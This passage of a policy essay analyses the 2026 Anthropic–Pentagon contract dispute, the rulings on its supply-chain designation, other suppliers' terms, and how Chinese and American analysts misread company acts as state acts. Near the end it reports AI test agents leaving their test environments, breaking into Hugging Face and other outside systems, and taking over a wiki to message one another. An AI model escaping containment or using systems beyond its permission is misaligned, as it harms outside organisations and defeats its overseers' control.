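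Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to take Claude without the limits. The threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous to use and that the Pentagon could not do without it.

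Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He wrote that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable to run them and the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to make it more reliable. On surveillance, he warned that AI could combine scattered records, many of which agencies can buy without a warrant, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

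The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others that relied on them six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed formal designations on 3 March. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

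### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems. The government had never publicly applied such a label to an American company, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the newer law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

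| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Reach | Military and other national security systems | Government information technology more broadly, including civilian agencies after a further review |
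| Outcome | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. Lin answered that many software vendors could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it.

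Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The penalties began the day after Amodei's statement and went far beyond ending a contract. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

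The D.C. Circuit had already declined in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the court's final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. He reasoned that Anthropic deliberately changes how its product works when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that such changes count as manipulation under section 4713. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as RedState reported, but he held that the law applies to what a supplier does, regardless of its motives.

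On this point the two rulings are compatible, since only the statute Lin applied requires an adversary. Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Katsas saw a contract dispute because the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of its public advocacy and excluded it only when it refused an essential term, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Lin noted that the Pentagon had tolerated the two limits for about two years and never mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

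The judges reached different conclusions partly because they were reviewing different acts. Lin's case included the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and politics and announced the widest penalties, while Katsas's case concerned only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. But they also interpreted similar evidence differently. The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating in March if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought it would not have kept negotiating with a company it truly suspected of sabotage.

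Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from Katsas's ruling. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it comes at the end of a list of hostile ones. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. According to the National Law Review, that reading could let the government designate a software company merely because the company can cut off customers who don't pay.

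On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. Until it does, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the broadest penalties, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

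### The best case for each side

The government's argument begins with democratic authority, since voters can remove a president who misuses force but not Anthropic's chief executive. Michael welcomed the appeals ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command" (quoted in MeriTalk).

There is also a practical argument that Claude could fail in combat. A warship might use it to tell incoming missiles from decoys, and the model might stop halfway because it classed the task as autonomous warfare. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". At the hearing in May, he stressed that such models are unpredictable, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

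Somebody also has to interpret written limits. "Lethal autonomous warfare" might or might not include a gun that automatically shoots down a manned aircraft. In a court declaration, Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. A ship's crew with 40 seconds to respond could not wait for the company to answer.

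The evidence for this danger is thin, however. Lin found that the two limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see what the Pentagon was doing. The refusals that the government's lawyers cited most often involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas put more weight on what Anthropic could train a model to refuse. That concern is a much better reason to keep Claude out of missile defence than to stop it from scheduling lorry repairs. Katsas still accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of reviewing every use.

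Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had based the limits on its observations of the models' behaviour and was not second-guessing how officers conduct operations. A company that warns a customer against a lethal use of its product gives up sales, so its warning deserves some weight. A customer that disagrees can buy elsewhere without punishing the company for speaking up.

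The case for Anthropic's position also has gaps. The Pentagon could test for itself how reliable Claude is in weapons, and Anthropic has no special authority to decide when autonomous weapons are ready for war. Amodei's complaint that surveillance law is out of date is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but less clearly a reason for a supplier to set the rule in the meantime. Anthropic also told the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so reliability was not its only concern.

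Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could change suppliers. The government has a strong case for doing so, since no army should have to depend on a product whose maker objects to how the army may want to use it. It has a very weak case for forbidding a company that makes army boots from using Claude for payroll, and the government's lawyers did not defend that ban.

### What the other suppliers signed

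Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard for classified work shortly before Anthropic's deadline, Axios reported. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's order, and later published parts of the contract. The published terms allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

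The weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's limit because it applies only where the government's own rules require human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require an officer to approve each shot. When OpenAI published parts of the contract, it said the agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not relax the limits.

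OpenAI pointed to other safeguards. It would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve staff with security clearances. It could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the reported safety arrangements as "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just won the work, but the safeguards do have a legal weakness. If OpenAI used its safety software to block a lawful military task, that would be much the same as what Katsas later classed as manipulation.

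Google signed a classified agreement in April that allows its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information, a technology news site. The agreement reportedly states that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a longer list of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

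| Company | Basic permission | Stated limit on autonomous weapons | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon refused) | All uses except two | No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, through its contract |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | None directed independently by AI where existing rules require human control | Mostly the government, though OpenAI keeps its safety software |
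| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight | The government |
| xAI (as reported) | All lawful uses | None reported | The government |

Three of the four companies have stated objections to some form of autonomous weapon, but they differ on who can decide that a particular use is forbidden. The Pentagon was willing to accept language about human oversight as long as no supplier could use it to stop a lawful operation. A rival who compared only the companies' public statements might miss this condition and think that OpenAI and Google had won the limits that Anthropic failed to get.

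### What the refusal told a rival

Anthropic took a large risk to keep its two limits. The Pentagon award was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the threatened designation could cost far more. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it about the penalties, and a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

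Anthropic had good reason to stress these losses in court, and it has done well since. Katsas noted that its reported valuation had risen to more than $900 billion after the exclusion. When it listed its shares on 19 November, it raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's Romanian report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This success does not show that the penalties were harmless, because Lin had blocked the widest of them since 26 March. The refusal is informative mainly because of what Anthropic could expect at the time. On 26 February it knew what Hegseth had threatened but could not know that a judge would step in. A company that cared little about the two limits would probably have given way.

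Anthropic might also have calculated that refusing would please its staff and customers. Even then, the refusal is evidence that it will keep the limits, at least as long as staff and customers care about them.

Anthropic's limits should reassure a foreign government less than the dispute over them suggests. The ban on mass surveillance protects only Americans. Anthropic bans autonomous weapons largely because current models are unreliable, so it could drop that ban as models improve. In other respects Anthropic was a willing military supplier. RedState reported that it allowed weapons development and offensive cyber operations, although Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael complaining on television in November that its terms forbid weapons development. Amodei's statement of 26 February described AI as a means to defeat America's autocratic adversaries.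 An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Claude will not choose targets for American drones this year, but not that Anthropic wants a weaker American military.

The refusal constrained the government even less. The Pentagon lost no autonomous weapons capability it had been using, since Anthropic had never allowed Claude to run such weapons, and other developers were ready to sign. Replacing Claude in other work took longer. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the armed forces 180 days to remove it, and they used it to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. Even then, Anthropic had no leverage over the war, because it could not switch off models the Pentagon had already installed and had promised to keep serving the military during any transition. A supplier's refusal can restrain a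 government only in tasks that need something the supplier has not yet delivered.

Some of Anthropic's products were harder to replace. Weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, the model with strong hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. Officials might have had more reason to accept a limit on Mythos if Anthropic had set one.

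The dispute is ambiguous evidence of the government's intentions. The Pentagon may have wanted the option of using AI to run autonomous weapons, or it may have objected to a supplier having a veto over anything. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, which fits the second explanation well, but a government that planned to build such weapons would also have had good reason to say this.

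This ambiguity affects the later understanding in Shenzhen. Bessent said in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Nine months earlier, the Pentagon had punished a supplier for insisting on something similar in a contract. A government can consistently intend to keep humans involved and refuse to let a company enforce that. But because the government rejected an outside check, others have to rely more on its word.

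### Does punishing one company make the others' agreement worth less?

If the government punishes a company that objects, other companies have more reason to endorse promises they privately doubt. A rival who understands this should discount those endorsements.

The size of the discount depends partly on which court was right. If Lin was right that the government punished Anthropic for speaking out, suppliers may still quietly turn down contract terms, but a rival will hear less about it and can no longer assume that a silent supplier has accepted the terms. If Katsas was right that the Pentagon acted only because Anthropic refused the term, suppliers can still criticise policy publicly but may stop asking for strict terms in private. Pressure not to speak out would hide more information from a rival, while pressure not to refuse terms would remove more of the actual restraint.

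Some evidence suggests that companies are afraid. Lin concluded that officials meant to make an example of Anthropic, presumably to deter other AI companies and defence contractors. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the penalties would chill professional debate. At a hearing, a government lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. But the warnings came from people supporting Anthropic's case, who predicted that others would keep quiet but did not document anyone doing so.

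The order of events is evidence against the idea that punishing Anthropic led other companies to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said on 24 February that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard. OpenAI announced its deal on the day of the first penalties, too soon for them to have been the main cause, though Hegseth's threats were public by then. Google signed later, but it had dropped its ban on weapons more than a year before. If these companies would have agreed anyway, their agreement was already weak evidence before Anthropic was punished, and the punishment did little to change that.

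Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic ten days after the formal designation, as did retired senior officers and four technology trade associations. But the employees signed in a personal capacity, and companies can object through a trade association without putting their own names on the complaint. This is roughly how people would behave if they were somewhat afraid but not terrified.

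The best counterargument is that Anthropic survived its quarrel with the Pentagon. Before 2026, foreign analysts could only guess whether any American AI developer was independent of the government, but now they have a clear case. If a developer of similar size endorsed a Pentagon promise next year, a rival state would have better grounds for thinking the developer could have refused. The quarrel may also have corrected the belief, which worries Patell and Guest, that American companies and the American state are closely linked.

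Few defence suppliers could count on the same outcome. Anthropic had a huge civilian business, eager investors and the money to fight in two courts at once. An integrator that earns nearly all its income from the Pentagon would probably not last six months under the same designation. Such companies often build the screens on which officers approve strikes, so they know best whether a promise of human control is real. The punishment has therefore probably done the most damage to the value of their endorsements, which are the ones a rival most needs.

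That conclusion would look wrong if a mid-sized contractor publicly refused a Pentagon term and kept its other military work, or if new contracts let suppliers enforce limits stricter than the law. A ruling by the full D.C. Circuit that section 4713 covers only deceptive conduct would also weaken it, because it would make refusal safer. The most direct support would be leaked emails in which a supplier's engineers doubted a promise their company had publicly endorsed, and its managers cited Anthropic's treatment as the reason to keep quiet.

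## How a rival government reads what companies do

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon can change a foreign government's view of American promises only if officials there believe that the company and the state really disagreed. Jervis's 1968 paper gives a general reason why they might not believe this. Its ninth hypothesis is that governments tend to see other states' behaviour as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is".

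### Why rivals look better organised than they are

Jervis's main explanation is familiarity. Officials know how messy their own government's decisions are, because they have sat through the arguments between ministries and watched people misunderstand instructions. They see only the finished policy of a foreign government. They then construct a rational plan to explain it, although they know the same method could not explain their own side's policies. They are also reluctant to accept that an incident has nothing to do with their theory of a rival, so they fit too many events into one pattern.

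The evidence comes mostly from diplomatic history. In the late 1880s, Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their representatives on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own people were obeying instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious. Jervis found similar reports outside diplomacy. In labour disputes, unions and managers may each wrongly believe that a distant headquarters controls the other side, and Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tend to think the other party is more disciplined. These cases illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it, so they don't show how often governments make the mistake.

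Jervis's tenth hypothesis is that governments assume the part of a foreign state they hear from most speaks for the whole state. In 1918, the Allies wrongly thought Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had mostly talked to the foreign minister, who belonged to a minority that favoured doing so. A Chinese analyst who follows American AI through companies' blog posts and policy papers could make the same mistake by taking the views of the company that publishes most for those of the US government.

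### AlphaGo and the Chinese army

AlphaGo is the best-documented case of a civilian AI system entering a rival's military planning. Google bought its developer, the London company DeepMind, in 2014, and DeepMind's founders said Google had agreed not to use their technology for military purposes. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016 and China's best player, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

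Kania (2017) recounts in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the Chinese army held high-level seminars after the first AlphaGo match on what it meant for war. Strategists thought a system that could plan in such a complex game might one day help commanders plan battles. Some expected fighting to become so fast that keeping humans involved in decisions would be a liability. Kania observes that the army, which usually drew its lessons from other countries' wars, had drawn these from a game.

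*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* traces this interest over a longer period. The study covered every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title, a total of 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 and more than 800,000 Chinese characters. The writers were mainly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, and most worked for military institutes, universities or companies. The study combined a review of every article with a software word count.

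Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined. Chinese writers treated it both as a rival to measure themselves against and as a model to copy. They worried mostly about catching up, although many Americans at the time believed China was already ahead.

The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles was about AlphaGo and concluded that the system's success could revolutionise military decision-making. One of its authors, Hu Xiaofeng of the army's National Defence University, wrote elsewhere that AlphaGo, which played a board game, and Deep Green, a Pentagon research project on software for battlefield commanders, had both been an inspiration. Hu drew the same lesson from both, warning that a country that fell behind in this field might never catch up, because a war might not leave it enough time.

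Chinese interest in military AI was slight until 2015. It grew after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep America's military lead through new technology, and again after AlphaGo's victory. When the White House published two reports on AI in 2016, many Chinese strategists took them as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. China issued its own national plan in July 2017, and some foreign analysts thought it closely resembled the American documents. The Pentagon, the White House and DeepMind, the London company that built AlphaGo, had acted separately, but observers in Beijing could easily see their actions as one campaign.

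The officers had good reason to think that AlphaGo's methods might be useful in war. A Chinese planner who assumes that the Pentagon can buy whatever Google develops will often be right, and assuming otherwise could be dangerous. But the assumption is a much less reliable guide to intentions, because the Pentagon's ability to buy a system doesn't show why Google developed it or what the American government plans to do with it.

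It is unclear how many of the writers confused American companies with the American government. The 140-article study counted references to the United States but did not measure whether writers distinguished the two. The AlphaGo finding that Patell and Guest quote is more direct evidence that some writers confused them. It comes from Xiao's doctoral dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*.

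The study used only open sources, so it could not cover secret assessments or internal documents. The articles it drew on do not represent the army's official position. People who write about military AI usually believe in it, and an engineer hoping for a bigger budget has reason to make America's lead sound alarming. The few sceptics included Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that AI might bring the army "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

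The sample ends in 2022, just as chatbots were becoming popular. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers related to the Chinese army. It found that many of the army's decision-makers were starting to recognise major obstacles to using AI, so the earlier enthusiasm may have cooled.

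### What Chinese writers made of the Anthropic dispute

The AlphaGo case involved no open quarrel between company and state, but Anthropic's dispute with the US government in February 2026 was very public, and Chinese observers noticed it at once. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, the state-affiliated news site The Paper presented the dispute as Silicon Valley against Washington and reported that more than 550 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed the commentary and quoted another Chinese outlet on the "chaos at the heart of US tech governance".

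Other writers concluded that the state always wins. TMTPost, a business and technology site, wrote that idealists like Anthropic were "destined to be under the wheels of power". Many commentators in the Atlantic Council's survey argued that companies may choose whether to do defence work but cannot dictate how an army uses their technology. Some added that Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month, and took this as further proof that company ethics give way to the state.

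That last inference was probably wrong, because Anthropic had blamed competition for the policy change and was defying the Pentagon at the time. The commentators had fitted two separate decisions into a single story about state power, much as Jervis would have predicted.

A column called Xinzhi Observatory, on the Chinese news site Guancha, argued instead that Anthropic was treating both governments consistently, because Amodei thinks highly capable AI is dangerous in anyone's hands. The company could therefore accuse Chinese laboratories of copying its models and also refuse the Pentagon unlimited use of them. "It draws red lines in both directions," the column concluded, in ChinaTalk's translation. The column still held that Anthropic had contributed to American rhetoric about competition with China.

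Chinese officials directed their criticism at the US government. In early March, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI-powered reconnaissance of China's power grids with leading AI companies. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that the US government "even asks major tech companies to directly serve" its political and military aims, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). On 11 March, the defence ministry's Jiang Bin answered a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of companies' AI, as reported in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* reports that Jiang warned a dystopia like the one in *The Terminator* could come true. Mao's word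 "asks" implies that companies and the state are separate, but not that a company could refuse.

Chinese state media also disagreed about Anthropic. In June, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, a staff article in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, treated the company as a self-interested business. Anthropic had published a paper urging Washington to tighten controls on chips and on Chinese access to American models. The article called this "clearly outside its lane" and attributed it to fear of cheaper Chinese competitors. On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of China's state television, argued instead that Anthropic had become an effective tool in Washington's AI arms race, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*.

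The second view may be closer to how political analysts in Beijing think. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, writes that they look for a well-coordinated plot against China and often miss both Americans' sincere beliefs and the conflicts between Americans. Zhang traces this habit to the Mao era. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years that Amodei supports export controls simply because he believes democracies should lead in such a powerful technology. The acquaintance found this almost too simple to be true. Zhang's account matches the error in Jervis's ninth hypothesis almost exactly, though it is based on reading and conversation rather than a systematic sample.

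Chinese writers do notice splits between American companies and Washington, which counts against the simplest version of that hypothesis. They had an incentive to write about this one, because Anthropic was unpopular in China and the dispute embarrassed Washington. But an official could understand the dispute accurately and still think it makes no difference. If he believes that Washington always gets its way in the end, he will treat American companies as part of the state when predicting what America will do.

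### How Americans see Chinese companies

American analysts often describe China in much the same way. The 140-article study criticises analyses that reduce China's AI strategy to a top-down masterplan, and notes that many Americans have called for a similar "whole-of-nation" effort in response. Johnson (2025) describes a "new national system" in which the Chinese state builds computing centres and sets standards, while firms like Alibaba and ByteDance "are expected to operationalize breakthroughs at scale". This may be a good account of what the Communist Party wants, but it is weaker evidence of what the firms do, which also depends on their customers and profits.

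The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* has a similar weakness. It argues that, given China's policy of military-civil fusion, the army's use of DeepSeek was "only ever a matter of time". But it found that private companies, rather than state-owned ones, had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the army. Ordinary commerce could also explain the army's use of DeepSeek, since the models were capable and free to download, and the army was paying companies to build tools with them.

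However, the American reading is better supported than the Chinese one. Beijing promotes military-civil fusion, as McFaul, Bresnick and Chou explain in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. Anthropic won one of its two cases against the American defence department, but a Chinese developer that refused its army's terms would have little hope of winning a lawsuit against the defence ministry. An American analyst is therefore right to assume that Beijing could direct a company, but still needs separate evidence that it directed a particular act.

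### Company acts that can pass for acts of state

Jervis's last hypothesis is that people overlook how often the facts that fit their own theory also fit another. In 1940, Britain and Norway detected German ships moving towards Norway and took this as confirmation that the ships were trying to break out into the Atlantic. The ships were in fact on their way to invade Norway, which required the same course at first. An analyst who wants to know whether a company acted alone should therefore look for facts that would be different if the state had been behind it.

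On 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the company accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale *distillation*, or training a model on another model's answers. Chinese commentators compared the accusation to a thief crying thief, because Anthropic had trained its own models on data collected from the internet without permission. ChinaTalk reported that the technology site 36Kr suspected Anthropic of timing the accusation to help in its talks with the Pentagon.

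By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. It alleged that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude, including one with surveillance data apparently linked to the Chinese army. China's foreign ministry called the report a smear, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *央視「玉淵譚天」反擊 指用Anthropic等於把數據交給美國*. CCTV's Yuyuan Tantian claimed that using Anthropic's products amounted to handing data to the United States, citing evidence that included a letter to the US Senate and technical information Anthropic had shared with intelligence agencies. But a company would do these things whether it was working for its government or asking it for protection from competitors.

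In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control from using its models. Yuyuan Tantian later described the company's unequal treatment of users in different regions as commercial competition packaged as a safety issue. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards on hacking, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). A Chinese customer would have lost access either way, but in June the government was restricting what Anthropic could do.

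Companies also publicly blame foreign states for attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks on about 30 organisations. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that Chinese propagandists had tried to use ChatGPT to stir up American opposition to Trump's tariffs and to influence the debate over data centres, apparently with very little success. According to Washinmura's *OpenAI* (2026), which cites Reuters, the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that it was not familiar with OpenAI's research but "firmly opposes any groundless attacks or slander against China". The embassy might have given the same answer to an accusation from the State Department.

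Misreading a company's actions is most dangerous when nobody at the company intended them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then found that three of its models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three outside organisations during tests, and Meta confirmed a similar case in early August, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). In May and June, OpenAI agents had also taken over a German programmers' wiki and posted more than 10,000 messages to one another on it, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*.

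Chinese institutions mostly blamed the companies. Xinhua attributed the break-ins to technical errors and raised the possibility of commercial hype. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, criticised the slow disclosure of the wiki incident. The minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. That warning did not accuse Washington of having sent the models.

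The Hugging Face case was also unusually easy for a rival government to interpret, because few governments would attack a company in their own country and then help explain the attack in a rival's language. The victim was American, as Sherman (2026) emphasises, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. On 26 August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. Both their report and OpenAI's came with Chinese translations, according to ChinaTalk.

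People on both sides described the companies' products by nationality. State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted the fact that Hugging Face had used "a Chinese model", made by the company Z.ai, to analyse the attack. According to Fortune, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, complained that American models had limits on tasks that "Chinese models handle without issue".

The table lists some signs that could help an analyst distinguish a company's act from its government's. None is conclusive, because a government can quietly ask a company to act first.

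| Act | Suggests that the company acted alone | Suggests that the state was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Accusing foreign laboratories of copying | Officials learn of the accusation when everyone else does | Sanctions follow within days, and officials had drafted them before the accusation |
| Barring foreign-owned customers | Competitors keep selling to the same customers | A legal order covers every supplier |
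| Blaming a state for a cyberattack | The evidence comes from the company's own accounts, and no agency endorses it | Several agencies or allied governments publish the same finding together |
| Test agents entering outside systems | The agents were pursuing a test task, and the company opens its records to outsiders | The agents collected material of military value, and the company refuses outside scrutiny |

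The signs in the last row would be hardest to use if an American company's test agent turned up in the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials had already read in March that the Pentagon was discussing reconnaissance of such networks with AI companies, and an accident would look much like the operation they feared. The developer's statement that it was an accident would not be enough to rule out spying, because a government caught spying would want to give the same explanation. American officials could face a similar problem, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

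If the developer found the intrusion and Washington reported it before anyone in China had noticed, perhaps through the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, Beijing would have good reason to believe the explanation, because a spy agency would be unlikely to reveal an operation that was still working. If Chinese engineers found the agent themselves and the explanation came a day later, Beijing would have much less reason to believe it, even if it was entirely true.

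## When companies exaggerate what their AI can do

AI developers have reasons to overstate what their products can do, such as attracting investors or winning defence contracts. A rival government that believes the exaggeration may start to doubt a promise even if nothing about the promise has changed. In the earlier example, a government would lose 12 by breaking its promise to require human approval for strikes, and gain only 10 by letting drones choose their own targets. If the drones' maker boasts that they could win a war outright, a rival might put that gain at 15 and expect the government to break its promise, even though the drones are no better than before.

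### How to discount a claim

If an American company announced an AI system that can shut down any air-defence network within an hour, an analyst in Beijing could first ask who gains if people believe this. The company might win a contract, raise its share price or persuade Congress to restrict its foreign competitors. A company with an excellent product would have the same motives, so they don't show that the claim is false. But the claim deserves more weight if the company loses something by making it, such as sales.

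The analyst also needs to know what the company measured. "Any air-defence network" might mean six simulated networks with some of their defences switched off. The number of attempts matters too, because software that succeeds once in 50 tries is dangerous to a network that allows 50 tries but nearly harmless to one that locks intruders out after three.

Tests by outsiders are stronger evidence if the testers chose the tasks themselves and were free to publish results that embarrassed the company. The analyst should also check that two reports don't describe the same test.

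Even a genuine result may be far from a usable weapon. An attacker has to get into the network, avoid its defenders, find the flaw still unrepaired, and make the attack work at the right time. If the chances of these steps are 50, 50, 80 and 50 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones succeed, the whole operation has a 10 per cent chance of success.

### What an exaggerator's announcement is worth

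Suppose the analyst's government will urgently rebuild its air defences, at great expense, if it puts the chance of a real threat above 15 per cent. Before the announcement, it puts the chance at 5 per cent. A careful company would make such an announcement 90 per cent of the time when the threat is real and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. An exaggerator would also make it 90 per cent of the time when the threat is real, but 60 per cent of the time when it isn't.

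In 1,000 such situations, the threat would be real in 50.

| Company | Announcements when the threat is real | Announcements when it is not | Chance that an announced threat is real | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 45 | 95 | 32% | Rebuild |
| Exaggerator | 45 | 570 | 7% | Don't rebuild |

A government that mistook the exaggerating company for a careful one would rebuild its defences 615 times, 570 of them unnecessarily. Ignoring the company would be the better policy on average, even though the government would then miss all 45 real threats. With these figures, an announcement justifies rebuilding only if the company makes one in fewer than about 27 per cent of the cases where there is no threat.

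An independent test can restore some of the lost information. If a test confirmed 90 per cent of the exaggerator's true claims and 20 per cent of its false ones, a confirmed claim would have a 26 per cent chance of being true, and a failed claim would have about a 1 per cent chance. The government could then act on the confirmed claims without trusting the company.

The 15 per cent threshold applies to rebuilding, which costs 15 and prevents a loss of 100 if the company's claim is true. A software repair that costs 3 and prevents the same loss is worthwhile if the claim has more than a 3 per cent chance of being true, so even the exaggerator's announcement would justify it. An analyst can therefore doubt a claim and still recommend cheap precautions.

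### The bomber and missile gaps

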